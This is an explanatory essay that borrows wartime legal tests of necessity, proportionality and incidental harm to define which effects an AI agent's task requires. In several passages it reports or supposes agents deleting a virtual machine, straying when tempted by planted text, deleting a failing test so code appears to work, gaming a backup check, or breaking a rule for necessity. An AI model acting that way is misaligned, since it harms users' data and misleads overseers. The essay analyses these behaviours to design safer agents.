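# Military necessity and proportionality as models for separating an AI agent's required effects from its side effects

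## Why an AI agent needs a test for required effects

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to complete a task, such as a robot that moves things around an office or a program that manages someone's files and bookings. Anything useful an agent does changes the world, but its task may not require every change it makes. A robot told to carry a box across a room must move the box, but it can walk around a vase instead of knocking it over. Moving the box is a task-required effect, meaning a change that the agent must cause, or on a looser reading is justified in causing, to complete its task. Breaking the vase would be a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task does not require.

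Lawyers have worked on a similar problem for much longer. The law of armed conflict separates the damage an attacker may aim to cause from the accompanying harm to civilians, and sets conditions on both. Courts that review government measures ask whether the government could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way. Both bodies of law divide the decision into separate tests, and designers of AI agents can ask which of those tests would also work for agents.

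### The side-effect problem

The robot, the box and the vase come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), which discusses them in terms of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If the designer rewards only the delivery of the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over whenever that is quicker. The designer can deduct points for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. Amodei and colleagues argue that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. They also expect such disruption to be bad on average, since the existing state of a room or an office may well reflect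 what people want.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. It notes that they can arise even when an agent pursues a legitimate objective that matches its user's goals, because the agent's model of the world leaves something out, so bad design is not the only cause. Some side effects are unavoidable, so a flat rule against them would forbid the tasks that cause them.

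Current agents work on live computer systems, where a side effect can destroy somebody's data. In tests that gave language models access to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, *TheMCPCompany* (2025) recorded GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleting a virtual machine. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 models on everyday tasks in a simulated set of apps and used an automatic grader to flag "collateral", meaning an irreversible effect outside the task's scope. The grader flagged it in 1.5% of ordinary runs, and in 25.2% of runs where the researchers had planted text asking for a change in an app that the task did not need. Because they wrote that text to tempt the agent, the higher figure measures how easily agents stray when prompted to, and is little guide to how often they stray in daily use. The grading rule lets an agent read any app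 but write only to the apps that its task needs, so classifying an effect as collateral depends on first deciding what the task needs.

### Putting a price on change

Since nobody can name every vase, researchers have tried to penalise change in general. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent changes the world, and the designer usually subtracts that score from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is:

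total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state that results from the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state against which the designer measures impact. The function d measures the distance between the two states, and the weight β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of distance. The agent looks for the actions with the highest total.

Suppose that delivering the box earns 10 points, that the detour around the vase costs 1 point in lost time, and that d simply counts the objects that end up different from the way they started. Walking around the vase then changes one object (the box), and walking through it changes two. The totals for three values of β are:

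| Option | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry the box around the vase | 9 | 7 | −3 |
| Carry the box through the vase | 10 | 6 | −14 |

With no penalty, the robot breaks the vase. With a moderate penalty (any β between 1 and 9), it takes the detour its designer wanted. With a heavy penalty, it does nothing, because moving the box is penalised like any other change.

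That range can vanish. Suppose the task is to move twenty boxes, for the same 10 points and with the same vase in the way. The careful route now scores 9 − 20β, which beats standing still only if β is below 0.45. It beats the careless route, which scores 10 − 21β, only if β is above 1. No value of β meets both conditions, so as the designer raises β from zero, the robot goes straight from breaking the vase to standing still. Raising the reward to 200 points would restore the range, which would then run from 1 to just under 10. But to choose that reward, the designer must already know roughly how much change the task requires, which is the question at issue. The larger reward also makes the robot tolerate more damage. At 200 points and a β of 2, it would still finish the job if every available route broke 79 other objects.

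Krakovna and colleagues recognize that some tasks require destruction. Besides the vase, they give the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. A hard constraint against irreversible change would rule out the omelette however high its reward. They instead choose β so that the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from breaking the eggs. This works when the task's reward is high relative to the amount of change it involves. But the formula doesn't distinguish required effects, such as breaking the eggs, from side effects, such as breaking the vase.

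Experiments show the same tendency towards inaction. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment in which agents build and remove patterns on a grid, adding an impact penalty during training almost always reduced performance on the task, and no penalty was clearly the best. *RLVP* (2026) studied a different kind of penalty, on how an agent carries out its task, and found that training on this penalty alone, without a reward for the outcome, reduced task success to zero in every run.

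If a side-effect penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent has a reason to resist changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant in which the agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer cannot eat it. Designers can avoid this by measuring against what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but that baseline can give the agent a reason to undo the effect its task required. Suppose the agent's task is to save a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action only with inaction at that same step removes this incentive, but the designer must then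 find another way to count delayed effects.

An obvious repair is to leave the changes that the task needs out of the distance. If moving the boxes is exempt, any β above 1 protects the vase, whether the robot moves one box or twenty. The result then depends on what counts as needed. If the exemption covers every change that the robot's chosen plan requires, breaking the vase becomes exempt as soon as the robot chooses the straight route, because that route runs through the vase. The designer could instead exempt only changes that occur in every way of completing the task. But suppose the robot's principal, the person it works for, wants the box delivered within ten seconds, and only the straight route is fast enough. Every way of completing the task then breaks the vase, so the penalty for breaking it drops to zero. The penalty would also be zero if a hundred vases stood in the way, even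 though a prompt delivery is not worth a hundred vases, because the formula leaves out exempt harm however large it is.

### The legal tests

The law of armed conflict deals with these difficulties through several tests. They apply to AI agents only by analogy, since a commander and an AI agent can both pursue a permitted aim by means that also harm things outside it. The analogy does not concern weapons that use AI, which raise their own legal questions. Most of the tests appear in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. A simple example illustrates each test. A commander wants to cut off the enemy's ammunition, which is stored in a depot next to a block of flats.

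The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. Article 48 states the basic rule, and Articles 51 and 52 apply it to people and to objects. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Of the depot and the flats, only the depot meets this definition.

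Military necessity permits the measures needed to defeat the enemy, unless the law of armed conflict forbids them. The Protocol does not define it, but Article 52(2) reflects the same idea by requiring a definite military advantage. Other texts differ in emphasis. A summary table in LSU Law's *Application of basic Law of Armed Combat (LOAC) principles* presents necessity as a justification for measures that help to win quickly and efficiently. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* presents it as a limit, allowing a party only the means that its legitimate aims require, and notes that no authoritative international definition exists. On either account, destroying the depot after the enemy has surrendered would serve no military purpose.

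An attacker must take feasible precautions, which are practicable steps to avoid or minimise incidental harm. Incidental harm is the harm that an attack on a military objective does to civilians and civilian objects. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) applies this duty to the choice of weapons and methods, so a commander may have to use a smaller bomb or strike when fewer people are at home. Under Article 57(3), if two depots offer a similar military advantage, the commander must choose the one that would endanger civilians less if attacked. These duties apply even when the harm would not be excessive.

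Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule appears in Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol and again in Article 57(2), which requires commanders to refrain from such an attack and to cancel or suspend one already under way. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) explains that the Protocol was the first treaty to codify the rule, and that the rule is generally agreed to be part of customary law as well, which binds states that never joined the treaty. Gillard describes proportionality as one in a series of steps, though their order can vary in practice. The attacker verifies the target, takes precautions, and refrains if the remaining harm would be excessive. If even a careful strike on the depot would kill many residents for a small gain, the commander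 must call it off.

The least-restrictive-means test comes from constitutional and trade law, and it rules out a harmful measure if a less harmful one would serve the same aim. A city that bans leaflets to keep its streets clean fails the test if fining people who drop them would work as well. A government that blocks imports to protect public health may have to explain why labelling or inspection would not be enough. In European Union law, the test is one stage of a longer inquiry, in which a court also asks whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure is suited to it, and whether the result is reasonable given the interests at stake. Lawyers call that entire inquiry "proportionality", but in the law of armed conflict the word refers only to weighing harm against advantage.

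### Alternatives, and harm against gain

A decision-maker judges whether an act is necessary by comparing it with other acts that would serve the same aim, and whether it is proportionate by comparing its harm with its gain. An act can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the box holds urgently needed medicine, worth far more than the vase. Breaking the vase is still unnecessary if there is plenty of room to walk around it. If the box holds scrap paper and the only way to cross the room is to break an irreplaceable antique, breaking it is necessary for the delivery but far out of proportion to it.

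The penalty formula uses one number, β, for both comparisons. When the robot chooses between the two routes, it compares alternatives, and β has to be above 1 for the vase to survive. When it chooses between the careful route and standing still, it compares harm with gain, and with twenty boxes β has to be below 0.45 for the job to get done. The second limit is so low because the formula counts the moved boxes as harm. A commander counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects, and leaves out the wrecked depot because destroying it is the aim of the attack. The proportionality test also avoids the strict exemption's blind spot, because it still applies to harm that no precaution could prevent.

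The earlier steps of the legal sequence still require some judgement. The robot loses a point by taking the detour, just as a commander may need more time or fuel for a safer method of attack, and somebody has to decide how much can be given up before the alternative no longer counts as feasible.

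## Fixing the objective and sorting effects into intended and incidental

Each legal test compares an act with its aim, so the result depends on how someone describes the aim. If a robot's task is to deliver a box, breaking a vase in its way is a side effect, but if the task is to clear a straight path and then deliver the box, breaking the vase is part of the task. The law of armed conflict restricts such redescription by defining what an attacker may aim at. Lawyers must still decide which of an attack's effects fall outside the aim, and they disagree about how to do so.

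### What an attacker may aim at

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a lawful target only if it meets both conditions, effective contribution and definite advantage. It can contribute through its nature, location, purpose or use. An ammunition depot contributes by its nature, and a school by its use if soldiers turn it into a barracks. The advantage must exist at the time of the attack. A bridge on the enemy's only supply road may stop meeting that condition once the enemy has retreated beyond the river. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives*, customary law contains a similar definition, which also applies in civil wars.

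The two conditions leave open how close the link between the object and the fighting must be. Janina Dill's *The 21st-Century Belligerent's Trilemma* (2015) addresses this by counting the causal steps between an attack and the enemy's loss of military effectiveness. Destroying a power plant that supplies the armed forces counts as one step, because the forces lose something they need in order to fight. Lawyers widely accept such plants as military objectives. Destroying the army's food supplier takes two steps, because the soldiers first go hungry and then fight less well, and lawyers disagree about whether that is close enough.

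Attacks on civilian morale need at least three steps to weaken an army. The attack makes civilians' lives harder, they turn against the war or pressure their leaders, and only then, perhaps, does the army weaken. Dill argues that the Protocol permits one step at most, which rules out morale as an objective. In 1999 NATO bombed the Belgrade headquarters of Serbia's state broadcaster. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal doubted that disrupting propaganda would be enough on its own to meet the two conditions. In any case, Article 51(2), reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, prohibits the harshest way of attacking morale, which is violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

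Dill argues for the one-step limit by contrasting two ways of fighting. A state that fights efficiently picks the targets that will bring it most quickly to its ultimate goal, usually a political one. A state that follows what Dill calls the logic of sufficiency confines its attacks to what a contest between two armed forces requires, and pursues its political goals only after it has won. The Protocol's preamble makes its rules apply regardless of each side's cause. If commanders could measure advantage against their political goals, the list of lawful targets would change from war to war. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, the coalition assigned 1,799 aiming points to a mission that included suppressing the regime's ability to govern. Dill suggests that this aim may have added party offices and media facilities to the targets. Dill concludes that commanders must measure advantage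 against military victory, because it is the only goal the law can assume in every war.

Not everyone accepts this reading, and Dill concedes that the logic of sufficiency is highly inefficient and forbids some attacks even if they are expected to end a war sooner. An American military handbook links advantage to the full context of a state's war strategy, while a leading commentary on the Protocol treats an attack as a finite event, distinct from the war as a whole. Most commentators take the middle position that the advantage may come from an attack made up of several strikes. Counting steps is also inexact, because someone could describe the loss of the power plant as two steps, in which the radios fail and the army then fights less well. The count still gives a rough measure of how speculative a claimed advantage is, since the expected effect may fail to follow at each extra step.

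### How a wider objective hides harm

Harm that is part of the objective does not count as incidental, and the older law of land warfare shows how much harm this can exclude. Under that law, as Aurel Sari recounts in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025), an attacker could bombard a defended town as a whole, sparing only certain buildings, such as hospitals, as far as possible. The British Manual of Military Law of 1914 treated the destruction of private houses as lawful because it would show the local authorities that surrender was advisable. Since the town itself was the target, the ruined houses were hardly collateral. A 1907 convention on naval bombardment and draft rules for air warfare in 1923 moved towards naming specific military objects.

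Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol prevents a return to treating a defended town as a single target. It forbids any bombardment that treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives as one, if they lie in a city, town, village or similarly populated area. Suppose three ammunition depots stand several streets apart. If a commander could target the whole district, no houses would be left to count as incidental harm, whereas a commander who targets each depot must count every house that each strike is likely to damage. In a 2020 paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross describes this prohibition as absolute, so an attacker cannot plead that separate strikes were not feasible. However, its scope depends on the meaning of "clearly separated", which the United States took during the negotiations to require at least enough distance for an attacker to strike each objective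 separately.

A single object that serves both soldiers and civilians, which lawyers call a dual-use object, can raise the same problem. A power station that supplies a barracks and a hospital can be a military objective, but on Dill's reading the attacker may aim only to remove its military function. The hospital's loss of electricity counts as expected collateral damage, never as part of the military advantage.

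Lawyers also dispute how much of a building becomes a target when fighters use part of it. Sari would treat a residential tower as one object even if the fighters use only one flat, because that flat depends on the rest of the structure and the fighters need the stairs or the lift to reach it. Damage to the neighbouring flats would then not count as incidental harm, but harm to the residents and to any belongings that are not part of the structure still would. By contrast, in *Incidentality of the civilian harm in international humanitarian law* (2024), Luigi Daniele criticises arguments that treat civilian objects as military ones because a lawful target is nearby.

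### What makes harm incidental

Even when everyone agrees on the target, the law treats harm to the civilians around it in two different ways. If an attacker aims at civilians, or fails to distinguish them from the target, the attack is unlawful however much it would achieve. An attacker may cause incidental harm if feasible precautions could not have avoided it and it is not excessive. No treaty on armed conflict defines "incidental", and Daniele and Sari have argued over its meaning since 2024.

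Daniele argues that harm must qualify as incidental before anyone may weigh it against military advantage. He objects that recent writing has dropped this condition, so that lawyers weigh even civilian harm that is the main expected result of an attack. Sari, who calls this position the "Lesser Effects Thesis", finds three requirements in Daniele's article for harm to count as incidental. The attacker must not pursue the harm as the main result, the harm must be foreseeable but not almost certain, and the attack must not be likely to strike civilians directly and in larger numbers than lawful targets. In *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part I*, Daniele argues that when an attacker treats a crowd of civilians as an extension of the target they surround, the crowd becomes a direct object of the attack along with the target.

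Sari defines incidental harm as the undesired consequence of an attack directed at a military objective, however large that consequence is. He argues that the rules on distinction concern how an attacker directs an attack, so the outcome does not decide whether the attack breaks them. Firing a missile too inaccurate for a target in a big city is unlawful even if the missile malfunctions and hits nobody. He also lists cases in which civilians suffer the direct force of a weapon and lawyers still apply the proportionality rule. The civilian may be a passenger in a military vehicle, a bystander within the blast of a tank round, or a resident hit by an artillery shell that misses its target. If only secondary effects could be incidental, an army could hardly use explosive weapons lawfully anywhere near civilians.

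Sari then asks in what sense the civilian harm would have to be the "lesser" effect. If it must be lesser in number, a soldier who fires a rocket at one armoured vehicle and expects to shatter one streetlight is launching an indiscriminate attack, because the numbers are equal. Comparing importance instead already involves weighing the harm against the military gain, which makes a separate proportionality test redundant.

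In *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part II* (2026), Daniele replies that he never meant a fixed ratio. He leaves trivial damage such as the streetlight out of the discussion, and treats numbers as one factor alongside others, such as whether a less harmful method was available. He also gives up part of his original argument, which drew on the ban on area bombardment. The ban refers to a "similar concentration" of civilians, and he now agrees that this phrase compares other areas with cities, towns and villages, not the number of civilians with the number of targets. But he keeps the analogy, and asks why an army that may not flatten a district to reach scattered targets should be able to flatten a skyscraper to reach a few flats on different floors.

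Sari, too, concedes a point in *What We Are Really Arguing About*. He drops the word "fortuitous", which his 2025 article had used to describe incidental harm, and accepts Daniele's objection that the law requires commanders to predict this harm carefully, so it can hardly happen by chance.

Daniele and Sari still disagree about what counts as "undesired". Daniele points out that the International Criminal Court treats virtual certainty about a result as a form of intent. A commander who knows that a strike will kill hundreds of residents, and does not care, may therefore intend their deaths in the legal sense without desiring them. Sari replies that those rulings concern the state of mind a crime requires once a court knows what the attack was directed at, and that they do not settle what it was directed at. This reply keeps the required state of mind separate from the attack's target, but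 it makes a great deal depend on how anyone finds out what the attacker was aiming at.

Sari has the better case on the wording of the treaty, particularly since Daniele's concession about area bombardment. The three requirements in the 2024 article would also exclude the passenger in the military vehicle from the proportionality rule, against long-standing practice. Daniele's later position is harder to dismiss. He now calls an attack indiscriminate only when the expected civilian harm is so extensive that the lawful target becomes, in his words, a "fig leaf".

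### The tower block

Both authors test their views on Daniele's example of an attacker who bombs a high-rise full of civilians because an enemy unit is in the basement. Daniele had in mind the residential towers of Gaza, which he says were bombed without warning while dozens of families were inside. Suppose the building holds 300 residents and the unit has six members.

Daniele considers everything the bomb will foreseeably strike, which is the whole tower. He says he knows of no weapon that could pass through 15 or 20 floors, leave only a hole in each, and explode in the basement without bringing the building down. The attacker therefore expects to hit the residents first, in far greater numbers, and the six fighters last. On this view, the residents are an object of the attack along with the unit, so the attack violates the rule of distinction and the commander never gets to weigh the unit's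 military value.

Sari first asks whether the attacker directed the bomb at the unit, whether the weapon could hit it with some accuracy, and whether the attacker was also aiming at the residents, since an attack can have two targets. If the attack passes these checks, the residents' deaths are incidental, even if the attacker is certain that all 300 will die. The commander must still take feasible precautions and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. Sari expects that leveling the tower to reach a handful of fighters would almost certainly be unlawful under these two duties.

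The two accounts therefore usually give the same answer for the tower, but they differ when the target becomes more valuable. Suppose the unit is about to launch a weapon that would kill thousands of people in a city. On Sari's account, the commander weighs that threat against the lives in the tower, and the strike might be lawful. On Daniele's account, no military advantage can justify the strike as long as the residents count as an object of the attack. Daniele has a practical worry that attackers have used the language of proportionality to defend destroying towers like this one. A rule that forbids such attacks without any weighing makes them harder to defend, but it also forbids the rare strike that would save many more people than it kills.

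### Judging the aim by conduct

Daniele warns that a definition based on what the attacker desired comes close to self-certification, because any commander can claim not to have wanted the deaths. Sari replies that the commander's word is not decisive and that a court should infer the aim from objective signs.

He relies on the International Criminal Court's 2014 judgment in the Katanga case, which concerned a 2003 attack on Bogoro, a village in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges found that the attackers had directed the operation at both military objectives and civilians. They held that a court can infer an intention to target civilians from the means and methods of the attack, its discriminatory nature, the number and status of the victims, or the nature of the act itself. The inference was easy where attackers had killed civilians with machetes or fired aimed shots at them,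 since neither helped the attackers fight enemy soldiers. Where attackers had used force against a mixed group of fighters and civilians, the judges could not tell whether the attackers had meant to hit the civilians.

Sari adds another sign to the court's list, whether the attacker took precautions, and considers it the most telling. An attacker who does everything feasible to spare a building's residents cannot also be trying to kill them. Neglecting precautions is much weaker evidence of intent to kill because, as Sari notes, the attacker may be careless of civilian lives without aiming at them. In a shorter version of his argument, the Lieber Institute's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of "Incidental" Civilian Harm* (2025), he also suggests that failing to choose a feasible, less harmful method may itself make an attack indiscriminate. He offers this as a persuasive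 reading of the Protocol, and it is not yet settled law.

The scale of the harm is also evidence of intent. Daniele quotes a passage of the Katanga judgment that allows judges to infer an intention to target civilians when the harm to them is especially great. The Yugoslavia tribunal had reasoned similarly in an earlier case. He concludes that scale must help define what is incidental. Sari accepts the passage but reads it as a rule about proof, under which great harm suggests but does not prove that the attacker wanted it. The difference may be small in court, since on either view 300 deaths in an attack on six fighters would require a very good explanation.

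### Stating an AI agent's objective

An AI agent's principal can also set an aim so wide that almost nothing counts as a side effect. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. Deleting any virtual machine lowers the bill, so every deletion looks like part of the task. If the company had told the agent to shut down four named test machines, deleting a fifth would plainly be a side effect. The lower bill corresponds to the political goal in Dill's contrast, and the four machines to the limited military objective. The narrow instruction is less efficient in the same way, because the agent will leave a fifth idle machine running unless somebody extends the task. The company also has to fix the objective before the agent starts, because an agent that can restate its task afterwards can describe whatever it destroyed as something it was supposed to remove.

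Dill's one-step limit makes more sense as a check on the objective than as a cap on the number of steps an agent may take. An agent that fixes a software bug may have to install a library, run a test with it and then edit the code, and a rule that allowed only one step would forbid such ordinary work. But if an agent has to argue that deleting a colleague's calendar entries will free the colleague's time, which will speed up the project, which will please the client, the deletion is probably not part of what anyone asked for.

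An agent's separate objectives should be listed separately, for the same reason that the law bans area bombardment, which treats distinct military objectives as one. Suppose a folder holds 200 files and the principal wants three of them gone. Deleting the whole folder has 197 side effects if the objective lists those three files, but none if the objective is "the old folder". The choice of unit also matters for Lia and Dipta's grading rule, which let agents write only to the apps their tasks needed. Used alone, a limit on whole apps would miss an agent that deleted the wrong message in a mailbox it was allowed to use. Shared systems resemble dual-use objects. For example, an agent may have good reason to stop a server that runs a faulty report, but if the same server runs the payroll, the missed payments count as harm.

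After something has gone wrong, the agent's own account of its purpose deserves no more weight than a commander's. A reviewer can instead look at the record to see whether the agent checked who else was using the files and chose the narrowest command that would do the job. The record may also show whether the agent's plan relied on the harm. If an agent deletes a failing test so that a program appears to work, the plan depends on losing the test, so the loss is not incidental, whatever the agent wrote about its intentions. Attacks on morale likewise depend on the hardship they cause civilians.

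Sari's caution about missing precautions also applies to agents. An agent that made no backup was careless, but the missing backup does not show that it was trying to destroy the files. When precautions are present, they may be less reliable evidence of intent for an agent than for a commander. If developers train agents with a grader that looks for a backup step, the agents may learn to make a backup and then delete freely. A reviewer should therefore also check that the backup can restore the files.

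## Deciding what "necessary" means

A commander who calls an attack necessary may mean that it helped, that nothing else would have worked, or that nothing less harmful would have worked as well. Similarly, "task-required effect" can mean an effect that an agent must cause or one that it is justified in causing. Lawyers have argued since the American Civil War over what military necessity allows, and philosophers who write about self-defence have defined the idea more precisely.

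### From the Lieber Code to the Hostage Case

In 1863 the US War Department issued the Lieber Code, binding instructions for the Union army. *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2010) treats the Code's three articles on military necessity as the starting point for later law. Article 14 limited necessity to measures that were "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and allowed by the laws and usages of war. Article 15 accepted killing armed enemies, and other people whose deaths were "incidentally unavoidable". Article 16 ruled out cruelty, such as making people suffer for revenge.

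Some German writers before the First World War dropped the requirement that necessary measures be lawful. Their doctrine, Kriegsräson, took its name from a maxim that the necessities of war take precedence over the rules of war. They held that an army could break the law if that was the only way to escape severe danger, or if obeying might jeopardise the aims of the war. Luban (2013), in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, explains their reasoning that if an army cannot win while obeying a prohibition, nobody can expect it to obey, so the prohibition has no force.

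Percy Bordwell warned in 1908 that the doctrine, if read liberally, would soon replace the laws of war, and the American lawyer Elihu Root said in 1921 that it would leave a world without law. The army that wants the exception also decides whether it applies, and any losing army can say that the rules stand in its way. According to Hayashi's *Military necessity* (2017), the doctrine nevertheless remained influential among German lawyers until the end of the Second World War.

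In the Hostage Case of 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg rejected German generals' argument that military necessity justified acts such as killing civilians in reprisal during an occupation. The tribunal held that necessity permits any amount and kind of force to make the enemy submit with the least expenditure of time, life and money, but only "subject to the laws of war". It added that neither necessity nor expediency justifies breaking an established rule.

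The tribunal was more lenient about mistakes. In 1944, German forces devastated Finnmark, in northern Norway, under a scorched-earth policy. The judges found evidence that the destruction had not been militarily necessary, but they declined to convict the accused of it because he had honestly believed that it was. This standard is easy to meet, since a commander can honestly hold a mistaken belief that he never checked.

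### Exceptions that a rule must contain

Today, a commander can depart from a rule on grounds of necessity only if the rule itself says so. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) quotes the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I to this effect. The Hague Convention of 1907, for example, forbids an army to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. The Protocol allows scorched-earth tactics only in cases of imperative military necessity, and only in territory that the party using them controls. The rule against attacking civilians contains no such clause, so necessity never excuses a breach. The reason, according to a draft of the American manual on the law of war that Schmitt quotes, is that states already took necessity into account when they agreed to each prohibition.

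Even where a rule contains an exception for military necessity, the exception is narrow. *Requirements of Military Necessity in International Humanitarian Law and International Criminal Law* (Hayashi, 2010) limits it to measures that mainly serve a specific military purpose and are required for that purpose, where both the measure and the purpose are otherwise lawful. According to Hayashi's later thesis, a purpose requires a measure only if the measure is relevant to it, is the least harmful of those reasonably available, and does no harm disproportionate to the gain.

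Designers of AI agents can copy this arrangement fairly directly. Suppose a company forbids its agent to delete backups, and the agent runs out of disk space during an urgent job. If the agent deletes a backup because nothing else would let it finish, it is reasoning as the defenders of Kriegsräson did. The company can write an exception in advance, for instance for any backup that has a newer, tested copy. Without such an exception, the agent should stop and report that it could not finish. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes abandon a valuable job that it could have finished with a trivial breach.

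Hayashi also argues that military necessity permits actions but does not require them. In *Military Necessity as Normative Indifference* (Hayashi, 2013), he reasons that the law is neutral about who should win, so there is no reason for it to require an army to do what would help it win. For example, armies generally need to intern their prisoners of war, but the law does not require them to. A commander who spares people out of humanity therefore never violates military necessity, because he is only declining to use a permission.

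Hayashi's account also implies that a militarily pointless act is unlawful only if some other rule forbids it. Schmitt likewise denies that necessity is itself a limit on military operations, though he once held the opposite view. Corn and colleagues describe necessity as both an authority and a constraint.

An agent's principal wants the task to succeed, which is not a purpose of the law. Treating necessity as permission to act, rather than an obligation, is still useful. If an agent concludes that it needs to overwrite a file, it has answered one objection to doing so, but it can still ask first or hand the task back.

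### Whether civilian interests count

The Hostage Case made military necessity subject to the law but, in Luban's view, defined it far too loosely. Read literally, the tribunal's formula covers any lawful act that saves money or time. An air force could call it necessary to drop unguided bombs because they are cheaper than guided ones, or because its commanders did not want to wait for a delivery. It could always argue that the money or time saved might conceivably decide the war. Luban calls this convenience and objects that the definition gives civilians no weight except where a specific rule protects them.

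His own view starts from what people use the word for. An army pleads necessity to justify harming others, so it has to explain why a less harmful alternative would not have been enough. It must name something the alternative would have failed to achieve, and avoiding a very small risk, delay or expense is not enough unless the injury is smaller still. Judging necessity therefore includes weighing civilian interests.

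Luban's main example is a 2004 judgment of the Israeli Supreme Court on the route of the separation barrier. The court accepted the military commander's opinion that running the barrier over a particular hill gave more security than the route the challengers proposed. It still rejected the hill route, because the extra security was out of proportion to the extra injury to local inhabitants. Luban argues that the commander's opinion would have been enough under the Hostage formula.

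Martti Koskenniemi, a critic of that judgment, replies that courts cannot measure proportion this way without first deciding whose interests count. The court weighed military security against harm to Palestinian residents, but it could also have considered the interests of Jewish settlers or the justice of the occupation itself. Luban answers that the exchange between accuser and army determines what is compared. The accuser points to harm done to outsiders, the army names a military goal, and a more or less neutral audience compares the two. Luban's answer is more convincing about what to compare than about how much weight to give each item.

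### Four readings

To compare the competing ideas, let g(a) be the chance that an act a achieves the objective and h(a) its expected harm, both judged on the available evidence. Doing nothing counts as an available act.

- An act a is useful if g(a) is higher than the chance of success from doing nothing.
- An effect is indispensable if every available act that counts as successful also causes it. Since success is a matter of chance, somebody must choose a threshold t and count an act b as successful when g(b) ≥ t.
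- An act a is the least harmful among equally effective acts if no available act b has both g(b) ≥ g(a) and h(b) < h(a).
- An act a is marginally necessary if, for every less harmful act b, the extra harm is worth the extra chance of success: h(a) − h(b) ≤ v · [g(a) − g(b)]. Here v is the amount of harm that certain success would justify.

Taken literally, the Hostage formula is close to the first reading, and Article 14 of the Lieber Code uses the language of the second. The fourth reading simplifies an account in Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). Lazar does not assume that a single number v could settle every case.

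Suppose an agent has to bring a crashed booking system back online within the hour. Some repairs delete customers' half-finished bookings, and h is the number lost. The company would accept losing 30 bookings for a repair that is certain to work, so v is 30, and it counts any act with at least a 10% chance of working as successful. The last four columns show whether the loss is acceptable under each reading.

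| Option | g | h | Useful | Indispensable | Least harmful | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Restart one server | 0.85 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restart all servers | 0.90 | 20 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reinstall everything | 0.90 | 40 | Yes | No | No | No |

Doing nothing loses no bookings, so it needs no justification. Under the first reading, every repair is allowed, including a reinstallation that loses 20 more bookings than a full restart and works no better. Under the second, no repair is allowed, because the system has a 10% chance of recovering by itself, so the agent must wait. This result also depends on the threshold. If the company counted only acts with at least a 50% chance of success, one lost booking would become indispensable, since every successful repair loses at least one.

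The third reading rules out the reinstallation but allows the full restart, which loses 19 more bookings than restarting one server and raises the chance of repair by 5 percentage points. The fourth reading compares those two options directly. If a guaranteed repair is worth 30 bookings, 5 points are worth 1.5 bookings, which is less than the 19 lost, so the fourth reading rules out the full restart.

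### Why Lazar compares margins

Lazar reaches the marginal reading by testing simpler ones on a case of self-defence. A defender can try to stop an attacker by shooting her dead or by disarming her, which would break one of her ribs. If both would work equally well, he must disarm her. But suppose disarming her has a 0.5 chance of success and shooting her has a 0.9 chance. A rule that required the least harmful act with any chance of working would still require him to disarm her, even if that had only a 0.1 chance of success, because the rule gives no weight to the defender's life.

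Comparing only equally effective acts leads to the opposite mistake. If disarming the attacker has a 0.85 chance of success, this rule lets the defender kill her for an extra 0.05. Lazar considers requiring only "similar" effectiveness, but that would need a cutoff, and the same problem would arise there. He concludes that the defender has to compare the options in pairs, asking each time whether the added protection justifies the added harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) draws on the same intuition. Killing seems necessary if breaking the attacker's arm has only a 0.1 chance of saving the victim, but much less clearly so if the chance is 0.7.

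The third reading is of limited use because real alternatives are rarely exactly equivalent. Hurka (2008) points out in *Proportionality and Necessity* that the alternatives to war often achieve less of the good that war would, and sometimes carry their own risks. An agent's options will differ in similar ways, since the less harmful command is often slower or a little less reliable.

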